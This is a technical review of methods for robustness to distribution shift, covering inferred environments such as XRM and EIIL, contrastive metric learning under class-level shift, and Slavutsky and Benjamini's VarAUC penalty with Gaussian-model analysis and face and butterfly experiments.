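EIIL's results on Waterbirds also depended on tuning. Researchers usually chose when to stop training the reference model by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compares published results with and without these group labels. Without them, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 78.7% to 64.5%, below the paper's own ERM baseline of 66.4%. Just train twice (JTT), which trains a model briefly and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, falls from 86.7% to 71.2%.

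Their own method, XRM, trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each example therefore has one network that never trained on it and so cannot have memorised its label. If this network confidently predicts the wrong label, XRM usually replaces the example's label with the prediction. With two classes and 90% confidence, the probability of replacement is 80%. The labels that contradict the easy feature gradually disappear, which pushes both networks further towards that feature. At the end, the examples that either network misclassifies, judged by the original labels, form one environment and the rest form the other. XRM chooses its settings by the number of replaced labels, so it needs no group labels for tuning.

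Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.1% with XRM's environments and 86.5% with the true groups. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, it was 80.4% and 80.5% respectively. On Coloured MNIST, group DRO scored 10.1% with the original environments and 69.7% with XRM's, which is consistent with the calculation for EIIL.

XRM was less successful at replacing real domains. On five DomainBed datasets, CORAL averaged 64.2% with the recorded domains and 62.8% with XRM's environments, while ERM averaged 61.1%. Most of the difference between the two versions of CORAL came from DomainNet.

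Pezeshki and colleagues also tested their assumption on four versions of the coloured digits, which differ in which feature is invariant and which better predicts the label. Colour is easier to learn in all four. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that uses only the invariant feature.

| Invariant feature | Better predictor in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Invariant feature alone |
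|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM helps whenever shape is invariant, even if shape is also the better predictor. It therefore depends more on which feature is easier to learn than on which predicts better. When colour is invariant, XRM does much worse than ERM, and we cannot tell from the pooled training data which of the two features is invariant.

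### Newer signals, similar assumptions

Methods from 2026 look for the minority examples in other ways. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build a tree of classifiers that sends correctly classified examples down an "easy" branch and the others down a "hard" one. They state their assumption openly: after the first round of training, the model's prediction follows the spurious feature except in a small fraction ε of cases. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction ρ of the data, the share of minority examples among the model's mistakes is

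(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the "hard" examples, although they are only 5% of the data. Raising ε to 0.2 reduces that share to 17%. In practice, 82% of the landbirds on water reached hard branches.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids early stopping. Kumar assumes that a fully trained network fits typical examples with a common rule but memorises the exceptions, so its predictions for the exceptions are more fragile. Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted label changed. This flagged about 70% of the images in both minority groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group, but rebalancing the training data with these flags raised worst-group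 accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

These figures come from a single training run on one dataset. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour of the background, so the flagged images may be those in which the network relies on the background when that detail is missing. If so, the method might fail when the spurious feature is a fine texture that blurring destroys.

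When some group labels are available, using them directly may work better than inferring groups. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on validation images balanced by group. DISC, the best method without group labels in the same comparison, reached 88.7%. On CelebA, JTT scored 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without them.

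## New classes from a shifted population: why ordinary training fails

The methods for unlabelled backgrounds search for unrecorded environments, but they still assume fixed classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds. Slavutsky and Benjamini (NeurIPS 2024) drop this assumption and analyse why ordinary training fails under the class-level shift described in the opening section.

### Verification as a learned distance

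An ordinary face classifier has one output for each person in its training set, so it has no output for a new person. *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* (Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun) avoids this problem by training a network on pairs of images. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the faces are. The system accepts two images as the same person if this distance is below a threshold.

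Training only on pairs of the same person would fail, because the network could map every image to the same point and make all distances zero. The contrastive loss, which Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, introduced, therefore also pushes different people apart. For a pair at distance d, with y = 1 for the same class and y = 0 for different classes, Slavutsky and Benjamini write it as

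ℓ = y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

where m is a margin. With m = 1, a distance of 0.3 costs 0.09 if the two images show the same person and 0.49 if they show different people. Two different people at a distance of 1.2 cost nothing, so training stops pushing them apart.

Slavutsky and Benjamini evaluate a representation by its AUC, using the distances as scores. Suppose two same-person pairs have distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and two different-person pairs have distances of 0.4 and 0.9. The same-person pair is closer in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. A deployed system still needs a threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) reports that face recognition typically uses one so strict that very few different-person pairs pass. False matches then depend on the most similar pairs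 of different people, so one group can have a high false-match rate even when the AUC is good.

New test classes can come from the same population as the training classes. Chopra and colleagues tested one network on 40 people absent from training, who came from the same database as 96 of the training people. In *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between training and test images in experiments with new classes, using the means and covariances of a pretrained network's features. On a standard set of car photographs, the distance was 8.6 for the usual split, which has different classes in training and test, and 2.3 for a random split with the same classes in both. By swapping and removing whole classes, they built splits with distances over 200. Every method they tested got steadily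 worse at retrieving images of the right class as the distance grew.

### What changes and what stays fixed

In Slavutsky and Benjamini's formulation, the data arise in three steps. The population supplies an attribute value a, the attribute value determines which classes c are likely, and the class determines which images z are likely:

training: P(a) P(c|a) P(z|c)  
test: Q(a) P(c|a) P(z|c)

Only the first factor changes. Summing over a gives the two class distributions in the opening section. The aim is to learn a representation whose AUC does not fall much when an unknown Q replaces P.

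These assumptions exclude some common changes. A new camera changes P(z|c), because it makes photographs of the same person look different. If the attribute is hair colour and the new blond residents are older than the blond people in the training set, P(c|a) changes.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, created an extreme version of the shift using a known attribute, ethnicity. They trained one face network on images of 28,000 people drawn equally from four ethnic groups, and four more networks with a different group left out each time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on pairs of images from within each group.

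| Group tested | Trained on all four groups | Trained without this group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.92 | 80.25 |
| Asian | 93.30 | 83.97 |
| Caucasian | 95.67 | 90.88 |
| Indian | 94.02 | 90.17 |

Leaving out a group also removed a quarter of the people in the training set, but accuracy on the other three groups fell by less than one percentage point each time. The smaller training set therefore explains little of the drop in accuracy on the group left out.

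Linghu and colleagues found that balancing the training data, the obvious remedy when the attribute is known, does not fully equalise errors. They measured how unequal the groups' false match rates were, on a scale where 0 means equal. On one test set, a standard network scored 0.64 whether it had trained on balanced data or on a larger, unbalanced dataset. On another, it scored 0.44 with balanced training and 0.82 with unbalanced training.

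An added loss term compares each image with the ten most similar images of other people in the same ethnic group. On the first test set, this lowered the score to 0.58 with balanced training and 0.46 with unbalanced training. The result suggests that the important pairs are images of different people within one group, but the method needs a group label for every training image.

### A model with two types of class

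To show how ordinary training goes wrong, Slavutsky and Benjamini analyse a model in which each class is a point c in a space of several dimensions, and each image is that point plus noise:

z|c ~ N(c, ν_z I)  and  c|a ~ N(0, Σₐ)

There are two types of class. A fraction ρ of the training classes, more than half, belongs to the majority type, but most test classes belong to the minority type. The dimensions form three blocks, which differ in how much the classes of each type vary:

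| Block | Number of dimensions | Variance among majority classes | Variance among minority classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d₀ | ν₀ | ν₀ |
| Majority's | d₁ | ν⁺ | ν⁻ |
| Minority's | d₂ | ν⁻ | ν⁺ |

The variances satisfy ν⁻ < ν_z ≤ ν₀ < ν⁺. A dimension separates classes well if the classes vary more along it than the noise does. For example, wing spots might vary widely among the species of one butterfly family and wing outline among the species of another, while size varies moderately in both.

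The representation multiplies each dimension i by a weight wᵢ, so the squared distance between two images is D = Σᵢ wᵢ²(zᵢ − zᵢ′)². Slavutsky and Benjamini also simplify the loss to yD² + (1 − y)(m − D)². Unlike the usual contrastive loss, this also penalises different-class pairs with D greater than m, but its expected value can be calculated exactly.

Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the optimal weights favour the majority. Let w̄₁² and w̄₂² be the average squared weights in the majority's and minority's blocks. If ρ > 1/2 and

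h_l < (d₂ + 2)/(d₁ + 2) < h_u

then d₂w̄₂² ≤ d₁w̄₁², so the majority's block gets at least as much total weight as the minority's. The bounds h_l and h_u depend on ρ and the variances. The numbers of dimensions matter because many dimensions that each separate the majority's classes poorly can together separate them reasonably well.

Slavutsky and Benjamini say the condition requires d₁ and d₂ to be relatively similar, but it can be narrower than that. Their simulations use ν_z = ν₀ = 1, ν⁺ = 2 and ν⁻ = 0.1. With ρ = 0.9, these values give bounds of about 1.87 and 2.20. If the majority's block has 10 dimensions, the minority's must have between 21 and 24, so the proposition does not cover blocks of equal size. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and they also give a full solution that covers the equal case.

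### The optimum for one training population

Every dimension within a block has the same squared weight at the optimum, so there are only three unknowns: u₀² for the shared block, u₁² for the majority's and u₂² for the minority's. Setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives three linear equations. Two of the printed coefficients include a term at twice the value that the preceding derivatives give. After correcting this, the equations for d₀ = 5, d₁ = d₂ = 10, ρ = 0.9 and m = 1 are

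140.0 u₀² + 264.8 u₁² + 143.2 u₂² = 4.00  
132.4 u₀² + 434.8 u₁² + 178.5 u₂² = 5.62  
71.6 u₀² + 178.5 u₁² + 135.7 u₂² = 2.58

Each right-hand side is the average squared difference between images from different classes, in one dimension of the corresponding block. In the majority's block, the average variance among classes is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81. Adding the noise variance of 1 and doubling, because there are two images, gives 5.62. The same calculation gives 2.58 for the minority's block.

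Two images of the same class differ by 2 on average in every dimension, so the same weight on any dimension adds equally to the within-class distances, which the loss penalises. But weight on one of the majority's dimensions adds 3.62 to the gap between different-class and same-class distances, while equal weight on one of the minority's adds only 0.58.

The solution is u₀² = 0.0086, u₁² = 0.0095 and u₂² = 0.0020, so the majority's dimensions get almost five times the squared weight of the minority's. The next table shows the resulting distances, which the loss pulls towards 0 in the first row and towards 1 in the others.

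| Pair | Mean squared distance | Share of different-class pairs in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | 0.32 | – |
| Two majority classes | 0.79 | 81% |
| One class of each type | 0.64 | 18% |
| Two minority classes | 0.50 | 1% |

Pairs of minority classes are the hardest to tell apart, but they are so rare in training that they hardly affect the average loss. With a minority share of 10%, 81% of different-class pairs contain two majority classes and 1% contain two minority classes. The AUC for distinguishing different-class pairs from same-class pairs is 0.97 for two majority classes, 0.85 for two minority classes and 0.96 overall. If the minority share rises to 90%, 81% of the pairs contain two minority classes, and the overall AUC falls to 0.87.

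The minority classes are not inherently harder to separate. The model is symmetric, so training on the new population would give an AUC of 0.96 there. A single representation can also do well on both populations, as the exact model shows:

| Representation | AUC, 10% minority | AUC, 90% minority |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights for 10% minority | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Optimal weights for 50% minority | 0.95 | 0.95 |
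| Shared block only | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Slavutsky and Benjamini conclude that a robust representation should prioritise the shared block. In this example, using only that block makes performance identical on both populations, but worse than ordinary training on either. Giving equal weight to the majority's and minority's blocks, as the optimum for an even mix does, lowers performance by less than 0.01 in training and raises it by more than 0.08 after the shift. The shared block would do better with more dimensions or more variation among classes.

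The simplified loss may exaggerate the problem. The usual contrastive loss is zero for different-class pairs farther apart than the margin, so minority pairs could make up more of the remaining loss once training has separated most majority pairs. But Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulations use the usual loss, and ordinary training still favoured the majority's block.

### Pairs as inputs

Environment-balancing penalties do not apply directly to this problem. Slavutsky and Benjamini list three ways it differs from the setting the penalties were designed for, and resolve the first two by treating a pair of images as the input, as in the opening section.

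| | Earlier penalties | Class-level shift | After the change to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | The same in training and use | New ones in use | Two fixed labels, "same" and "different" |
| What shifts | P(image given class) | P(class) | P(pair given label) |
| Environments | Given | Not given, because the attribute is unknown | Built by sampling classes |

A problem can involve new classes without being a verification problem. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, 2025) studies a system that must recognise when an input belongs to a new class while the distribution of the known classes shifts. The guarantee for its method assumes that the new class is separable from the known ones. A verification system must also tell many new classes apart from one another.

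Written out for a pair x, with a and b as the attributes of its two classes, the effect of the attribute mix is

P(x | same) = Σₐ P(a) P(x | a, same)  
P(x | different) = Σₐ Σ_b P(a) P(b) P(x | a, b, different)

The mix appears once in the first line and twice in the second, so a shift in the mix changes the share of pairs with two minority members by a different factor for each label.

Hair colour can become a spurious feature in this way. Suppose that 10% of the people in training have dark hair, that each person's hair colour is fixed, and that half of all pairs show the same person. Both images then show dark hair in 10% of same-person pairs and 1% of different-person pairs, so two images that both show dark hair are of the same person 91% of the time. In a population where 90% of people have dark hair, this falls to 53%, so shared dark hair is much weaker evidence that two images show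 the same person.

### Which assumptions of invariance carry over

The penalties need a feature that is informative and has a stable relation to the label. The Gaussian model contains one, because distances in the shared block have the same distribution for every attribute mix, given the label. Using this block alone satisfies IRM's condition exactly but gives an AUC of only 0.77.

The equal weighting that reaches 0.95 does not satisfy the condition exactly, because although its mean squared distance is 0.74 for all three kinds of different-class pair, the distances vary less when the two classes are of different types. A penalty that tolerates small differences could allow this better representation, but strict invariance would rule it out. Real faces may have no equivalent of either solution.

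V-REx also assumes that no environment is inherently harder than another. The Gaussian model satisfies this assumption when the two blocks are the same size, because its two types are then symmetric. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that face data may not satisfy it, since their network, trained on equal numbers from each group, still scored between 92.92% and 95.67% depending on the group.

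Differences in label frequency are easier to handle. They contributed to IRM's failure on the three-colour digits, but when the examples are pairs, the researcher can draw equal numbers of "same" and "different" examples in every environment.

Getting enough distinct environments is harder. Sampling can produce any number of environments, but an attribute with two values gives only three kinds of different-class pair: two majority classes, two minority classes, or one of each. Every environment is a mixture of these three, apart from chance differences between individual classes. A thousand environments therefore do not provide a thousand independent sources of variation, and only environments that differ count towards Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold.

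The number of pairs can also be a misleading measure of how much data there is. Chopra and colleagues formed about 11 million different-person image pairs from only 283 people. If 10% of those people had some rare attribute, that group would have about 28 people and only 378 possible pairs of different people. More photographs of the same 28 people would add many image pairs but no new people.

Finally, some training classes must have the attribute value that later becomes common. If none do, as in Huber and colleagues' experiment, no sampling scheme can create pairs from that group, and the system needs data from the new population. Milbich and colleagues found that even a few labelled examples consistently improved performance on shifted classes.

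## Random subsets of classes as environments

Nobody knows in advance which attribute will shift, so Slavutsky and Benjamini randomise the mix of attributes in each environment. Their algorithm draws many small random subsets of the training classes, treats each subset as a synthetic environment, and penalises the model for performing unevenly across them.

### Drawing the subsets

Each training step works as follows:

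1. Draw n subsets of k classes each from all the training classes.
2. For each class in a subset, draw r pairs of images of that class, and r pairs that combine an image of that class with an image of another class in the same subset.
3. Compute the average contrastive loss on each subset's 2rk pairs, along with a score for the model's performance on that subset.
4. Average the losses over the subsets and add λ times a penalty that grows as the scores diverge.
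5. Update the network by gradient descent, then start again with new subsets.

Slavutsky and Benjamini call this hierarchical sampling, because it draws classes first and images second. The penalty can be IRMv1, CLOvE, V-REx or their own VarAUC.

They illustrate the idea with six training classes, two of which belong to a minority type. Of the 20 possible subsets of three classes, four contain both minority classes. The minority type makes up two thirds of the classes in those four subsets, compared with one third of all the training classes.

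The subsets must be small because a large random subset resembles the whole training set. If a share ρ of the training classes has some attribute, its share in a random subset of k classes has a standard deviation of about √(ρ(1 − ρ)/k), as long as k is much smaller than the number of training classes. For a 10% minority, this gives:

| Classes per subset | Standard deviation of the minority's share | Subsets in which the minority exceeds half |
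|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 100 | 0.03 | practically none |

Subsets of two classes vary the most, but they allow only three mixes. These occur as often as the three kinds of different-class pair in the previous section (81%, 18% and 1%).

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, prove a related result for random subsets of individual examples. With enough subsets, at least one will probably come close to the unknown test mix, provided that everything in the test mix also occurs in training. Larger subsets require many more draws. If the minority's share rises from 10% to 90%, an even chance of drawing a subset within ten percentage points of the new share requires about 69 subsets of two classes, but about 1.9 million subsets of ten.

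### Balancing AUC instead of loss

V-REx would balance the subsets' losses, but Slavutsky and Benjamini argue that the loss is a poor measure of performance when a model learns distances. Most pairs of different classes are easy to tell apart, so performance soon levels off while the distances, and therefore the losses, continue to vary. Training only on the hardest pairs is a common remedy, but it makes the losses and gradients noisy.

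Suppose that in one subset all same-class pairs are at a distance of 0.1 and all different-class pairs are at 0.6, while in another subset these distances are 0.3 and 0.4. With the margin of 0.5 used in the experiments, the average contrastive loss is 0.005 in the first subset and 0.05 in the second. V-REx would penalise this difference, even though the AUC is 1 in both subsets because every same-class pair is closer together than every different-class pair.

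The AUC itself cannot guide gradient descent, because it only counts how often the same-class pair is closer. A small change in the network usually leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth function of the gap between the two distances:

AUC(S) ≈ average of σ(d_different − d_same), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−βt))

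The average runs over all combinations of a same-class pair and a different-class pair in the subset S. A gap of zero counts as one half, and a large positive gap counts as almost 1. As β grows, σ approaches the original yes-or-no count. The VarAUC penalty is the variance of these smooth AUCs across the subsets:

R = Var(AUC(S₁), …, AUC(Sₙ))

A large β brings the smooth AUC close to the true AUC, but it gives almost no gradient for the comparisons that the model gets most wrong. With β = 10, the two subsets above have smooth AUCs of 0.993 and 0.731, so the penalty still treats them as unequal. With β = 50, the values are 1.000 and 0.993. When the distances are in the wrong order by 0.3, the slope of σ is 0.45 with β = 10 and about 0.00002 with β = 50. Slavutsky and Benjamini do not list β among their settings.

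In practice they minimise the standard deviation, s, instead of the variance, for both VarAUC and V-REx. With Ā for the mean AUC over the n subsets, the gradient of the VarAUC term is

(λ/(ns)) Σₗ (AUC(Sₗ) − Ā) ∇AUC(Sₗ)

Gradient descent therefore raises the AUC in subsets where it is below average and lowers it where it is above average. V-REx balances environments by changing the weight on each one's loss, whereas VarAUC keeps those weights equal and adds separate gradients. The ordinary loss counteracts the pressure to lower the AUC in easy subsets.

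### How many subsets

If no subset contains two classes with a given attribute, the model never has to tell such classes apart in that training step. Slavutsky and Benjamini choose n to make this unlikely. The user sets ρ, the smallest share of the training classes for which an attribute should count, and α, the acceptable probability that no subset contains two classes with that attribute. If φ₀ is the probability that a subset contains no such class and φ₁ the probability that it contains exactly one, then all n subsets fail with probability (φ₀ + φ₁)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives

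n ≈ ln α / ln(φ₀ + φ₁)

For N training classes, with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the two probabilities are

φ₀ = C((1 − ρ)N, k) / C(N, k)  and  φ₁ = ρN · C((1 − ρ)N, k − 1) / C(N, k)

The published formula for φ₁ should have k − 1 where it has k, because a subset of k classes with exactly one minority class has k − 1 majority classes. With 100 training classes, a 10% minority and k = 2, the published formula gives an impossible probability of 8.09 and would make n negative. The corrected formula gives 0.18.

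With many training classes and a 10% minority, a subset of two contains two minority classes with probability 0.01, so φ₀ + φ₁ is 0.99. For α = 0.5, n is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69. Slavutsky and Benjamini used 68. This α is lenient, since about half of all training steps then have no subset with two minority classes. But each step draws new subsets, so the chance of ten such steps in a row is about 0.1%. For each step to have a 95% chance of including a subset with two minority classes, n would have to be 298.

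This formula cannot determine the size of the subsets, because it only ensures that minority pairs appear in training, and a balancing penalty also needs the subsets to differ from each other. With k = 10, three subsets would be enough for α = 0.5, and with k = 100 a single one would nearly always be enough. Large subsets therefore look best by this criterion, but their mixes barely differ, which leaves little for a variance penalty to penalise.

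### The simulation

Slavutsky and Benjamini tested the algorithm on the Gaussian model of the previous section, with the same three blocks and extra dimensions that don't separate any classes. The network was a linear map to 16 numbers, trained with the usual contrastive loss, with distance measured by the angle between two images' representations. Every training step used 68 subsets of two classes with ten pairs per class, so each subset had ten same-class and ten different-class pairs. They kept n at 68 whether the minority made up 5%, 10% or 30% of the training classes.

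The two baselines were ordinary training (ERM) and hierarchical sampling without a penalty. The table gives the average AUC over ten repetitions after the shift, when the former minority has become the majority.

| Method | 5% minority in training | 10% minority | 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.883 |
| Sampling alone | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
| Sampling with IRM | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.880 |
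| Sampling with CLOvE | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.878 |
| Sampling with V-REx | 0.729 | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| Sampling with VarAUC | 0.767 | 0.838 | 0.881 |

VarAUC improved on ERM by 0.036 with a 5% minority and by 0.030 with a 10% minority. Both gains exceed the standard deviation between repetitions, which was at most 0.019 for the two methods in these settings. With a 30% minority the shift is milder, and no method helped. CLOvE gained 0.014 with a 5% minority and nothing with the larger ones. Dropout and a penalty on the size of the weights, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, made no notable difference under the shift.

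VarAUC's gains after the shift came with almost no loss on the original population. With a 10% minority, the AUC before the shift was 0.948 for ERM and 0.947 for VarAUC. But VarAUC recovered only about a fifth of the 0.140 that ERM lost in the shift. In the exact Gaussian model, a single representation can reach an AUC of 0.95 on both populations. The simulation is harder because it adds uninformative dimensions and compresses the data to 16 numbers, so 0.95 is only a rough guide to how much improvement is still possible.

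Slavutsky and Benjamini could not tune λ on the unknown attribute, so they made one up. They ranked the training examples along their first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, and marked the top 10%. They then chose the settings that worked best when this made-up attribute shifted. In the Gaussian model, the data vary most along the majority's dimensions, so the marked examples come mostly from majority classes. The tuning therefore did not reveal the real attribute, but the chosen λ suited a different shift from the one in the test. The chosen values ranged from 0.01 for IRM to 3 for V-REx, with 1.5 for VarAUC. All methods used the learning rate that was best for ERM.

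#### Conflicting results for V-REx

The paper's description of V-REx does not match this table. According to the appendix, both variance penalties did significantly better than the other methods with a 5% minority, but in the table V-REx scores 0.729, slightly below ERM. For a 30% minority, the text gives 0.902 for ERM and 0.911 for V-REx, while the table gives 0.883 and 0.880, so the text and the table cannot both describe the same runs.

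The appendix also reports significance tests in which V-REx beat ERM in six other settings, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.0041. Each setting had a 10% minority and five repetitions. Two used smaller representations, of 4 and 8 numbers, two changed the ratio between the variances of the classes, and two used unequal numbers of same-class and different-class pairs. VarAUC also beat ERM in all six, CLOvE only in the two with smaller representations, and IRM in none. V-REx may therefore help in some versions of the problem, but the main results do not support it. The evidence for VarAUC is more consistent.

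#### Which features the networks used

To see what the networks had learned, Slavutsky and Benjamini added up the weights on each input dimension and divided by the total. By this measure, ERM relied mainly on the majority's dimensions. VarAUC put more weight on the shared and minority dimensions, and the least on the majority's.

This measure can mislead because positive and negative weights cancel. A dimension with weights of +1 and −1 in two of the 16 outputs affects the distances but has an importance of zero. VarAUC's AUC of 0.947 on the original population also suggests that its networks still used the majority's dimensions heavily. In the exact model, a representation that favours the minority's dimensions as strongly as ERM favours the majority's would have an AUC of only 0.87 on that population.

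### What the sampling changes

Hierarchical sampling alone performed almost exactly like ERM at all three minority shares. This follows from how the algorithm draws pairs, although Slavutsky and Benjamini do not make this argument. ERM draws pairs of different classes at random from the whole training set, while hierarchical sampling first draws a random subset of classes and then pairs classes within it. Every pair of classes is equally likely to be drawn under both methods, so pairs of minority classes are equally rare. Because the loss is an average over pairs, grouping them into subsets does not change its expected value.

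The variance penalty depends on the grouping. Shuffling the same pairs into 68 random groups would give each group a similar mix, and the scores would differ mainly by chance. The sampling therefore matters only because it creates differences between groups for the penalty to act on. This assumes that every class has the same number of images. On real datasets, drawing classes first also gives more weight to classes with few images, so sampling alone could have an effect.

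Grouping may even waste data. If the 68 subsets contained 136 different classes, those classes could form 9,180 pairs, but the algorithm would compare only 68 of them in that step. In *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, Laenen and Bertinetto (2020) found similar waste in few-shot learning, where a model must recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers often train these models on "episodes", which are small classification problems with random sets of classes. They divide each episode's images into labelled examples and queries, and measure distances only between the two groups.

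For two popular distance-based methods, Laenen and Bertinetto liken this restriction to discarding pairs at random. In a typical batch of 20 classes with 20 images each, using every pair, instead of only those between labelled examples and queries, raises the number of same-class and different-class pairs by more than 150%. On the datasets in this comparison, training on all pairs gave higher accuracy than any of the episode designs tested, at every batch size. Their result concerns new classes from the same population and does not involve a balancing penalty, but it suggests that organising training around small random sets of classes has no benefit in itself.

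### The attribute or the individual classes

Two subsets can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the attribute. One pair of dark-haired people might be sisters, while another pair might look nothing alike. If most of the variation between subsets comes from such differences, the penalty mainly trains the network to separate all pairs of classes equally well, and corrects for the attribute only as a side effect.

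The Gaussian model allows a rough calculation, which is not in the paper. With the optimal weights for a 10% minority from the previous section, each of the three kinds of different-class pair has its own mean squared distance. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, these means have a variance of 0.0036. Distances also vary within each kind, because some classes happen to lie closer together than others, and this variance averages 0.0278. The attribute therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation between subsets of two classes, and the choice of individual classes for the other 88%.

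Larger subsets would raise the attribute's share only slightly, to about 19% with ten classes per subset and never above 20%. The total variation shrinks with larger subsets, as the standard deviations in the first table suggest.

The calculation also casts doubt on the criterion for choosing n. Subsets with one class of each type produce 64% of the variation that the attribute causes. Subsets with two minority classes produce only 18%, but they are the only ones the formula for n counts. With a 5% minority and n = 68, only 16% of training steps contain a subset with two minority classes, yet VarAUC gained most at this minority size. A typical step contains six or seven mixed subsets, which may explain the gain.

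Each AUC in the simulation is also noisy because it comes from only ten same-class and ten different-class pairs. If the true AUC is 0.95, the estimate from a single subset has a standard error of roughly 0.05. This is almost half the largest difference in AUC between types in the exact model, which is 0.12.

Research on few-shot learning suggests that some sets of classes are inherently harder than others. In *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021) measured the difficulty of random episodes by the model's loss on them. Difficulty was approximately normally distributed and largely independent of the training algorithm, network architecture and stage of training, so an episode that was hard for one model tended to be hard for others. The images drawn for each episode also affect its difficulty, so these results do not isolate the effect of the classes.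 They do imply that a penalty on differences between subsets will partly penalise differences that persist whatever the network learns.

Arnold and colleagues also found that changing the mix of episode difficulties in training can help a model with new classes. They reweighted the episodes so that every level of difficulty counted equally, which gave more weight to very easy and very hard episodes. This gave higher accuracy than favouring easy episodes, favouring hard ones or moving gradually from easy to hard. The method doesn't require identifying an attribute that makes episodes hard.

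VarAUC might work in a similar way. An AUC close to 1 cannot rise much further, so subsets that the network already separates well have similar scores. Subsets with a low AUC stand out, and the penalty pushes the network to improve on them. Minority classes are overrepresented in these subsets because ERM separates these classes poorly. This could explain why VarAUC did better than V-REx in the main simulation, since the loss still varies among well-separated subsets. It would also mean that the attribute's share of the variation in AUC is larger than the 12% calculated for distances.

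The published comparisons cannot confirm this explanation, because VarAUC both measures AUC and penalises its variance, while sampling alone does neither. One could separate the two effects by adding the average smooth AUC to the objective without penalising its variance. If that gave the same improvement, balancing would not be the cause. In a simulation, where the types are known, one could also give every subset the same attribute mix, for example one minority class and nine majority classes. Any remaining gain would have to come from differences between individual classes.

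### Whether class identity is enough

Lin and colleagues proved that pooled inputs and labels cannot determine which features are invariant. Drawing random subsets of classes requires knowing each image's class, which is more information than the image pairs and their "same" or "different" labels contain. Class identity might therefore supply the additional information needed to identify invariant features.

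Class identity does not meet Lin and colleagues' conditions for an auxiliary variable. Such a variable must not be a direct cause of the label, but the identities of the two classes in a pair determine whether the pair is "same" or "different". The algorithm avoids the most obvious form of this problem by forming environments from subsets of classes and drawing half the pairs in every subset from the same class. Knowing the subset alone therefore does not help to predict the label.

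The condition is stricter than this, however, because it requires that the subset add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. If two images are a moderate distance apart in the shared dimensions, they could easily show different people when the subset contains two people who look alike, but they almost certainly show the same person when the two people look very different. The subset does add information, so even the shared dimensions appear unstable across subsets of two classes. They are stable only on average, over many subsets with the same attribute mix.

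This violation is probably less harmful here than in Lin and colleagues' method, which searches for the partition that makes the features look least stable. That search could group all the look-alikes together and reject a useful feature. Random subsets are not chosen adversarially, so the shared dimensions receive only an average penalty, which is tolerable at a moderate λ.

Class identity also cannot show which attribute will shift. Suppose the people in a training set differ in both hair colour and age. Later, the share of dark-haired people might rise, or the share of older people might rise instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm learns the same representation, even though the best representation for one shift may be poor for the other.

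Slavutsky and Benjamini respond to this uncertainty by seeking robustness to every attribute that is common enough among the training classes, without trying to identify the one that matters. In the Gaussian model, this reduces performance on the training population very little. The reduction could be larger where a limited representation has to capture many attributes, or where some groups are inherently harder to separate. The simulation has only one attribute, with two values, and both types are equally easy to separate by design. Slavutsky and Benjamini leave shifts in several correlated attributes to future work.

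## Tests on faces, butterflies and long-tailed classes

Slavutsky and Benjamini also tested their algorithm on photographs of people and butterflies, where one type of class may be harder to separate than the other. In both tests they set the mix of the two types in the training classes, reversed it for the test classes, and withheld each class's type from the algorithm.

### Blond celebrities and a rare butterfly family

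CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Slavutsky and Benjamini removed people with fewer than three photographs, then made blond people 5% of the training set and 95% of the test set. A small convolutional network turned each photograph into 32 numbers, and each training step used 150 random subsets of two people.

ETHEC contains 47,978 images of butterflies from 561 species in six families. Slavutsky and Benjamini used two of the families, Lycaenidae and Nymphalidae, and removed species with fewer than five images. Nymphalidae made up 10% of the species in training and 90% in testing. The network turned each image into 16 numbers, and each step used 200 subsets of two species.

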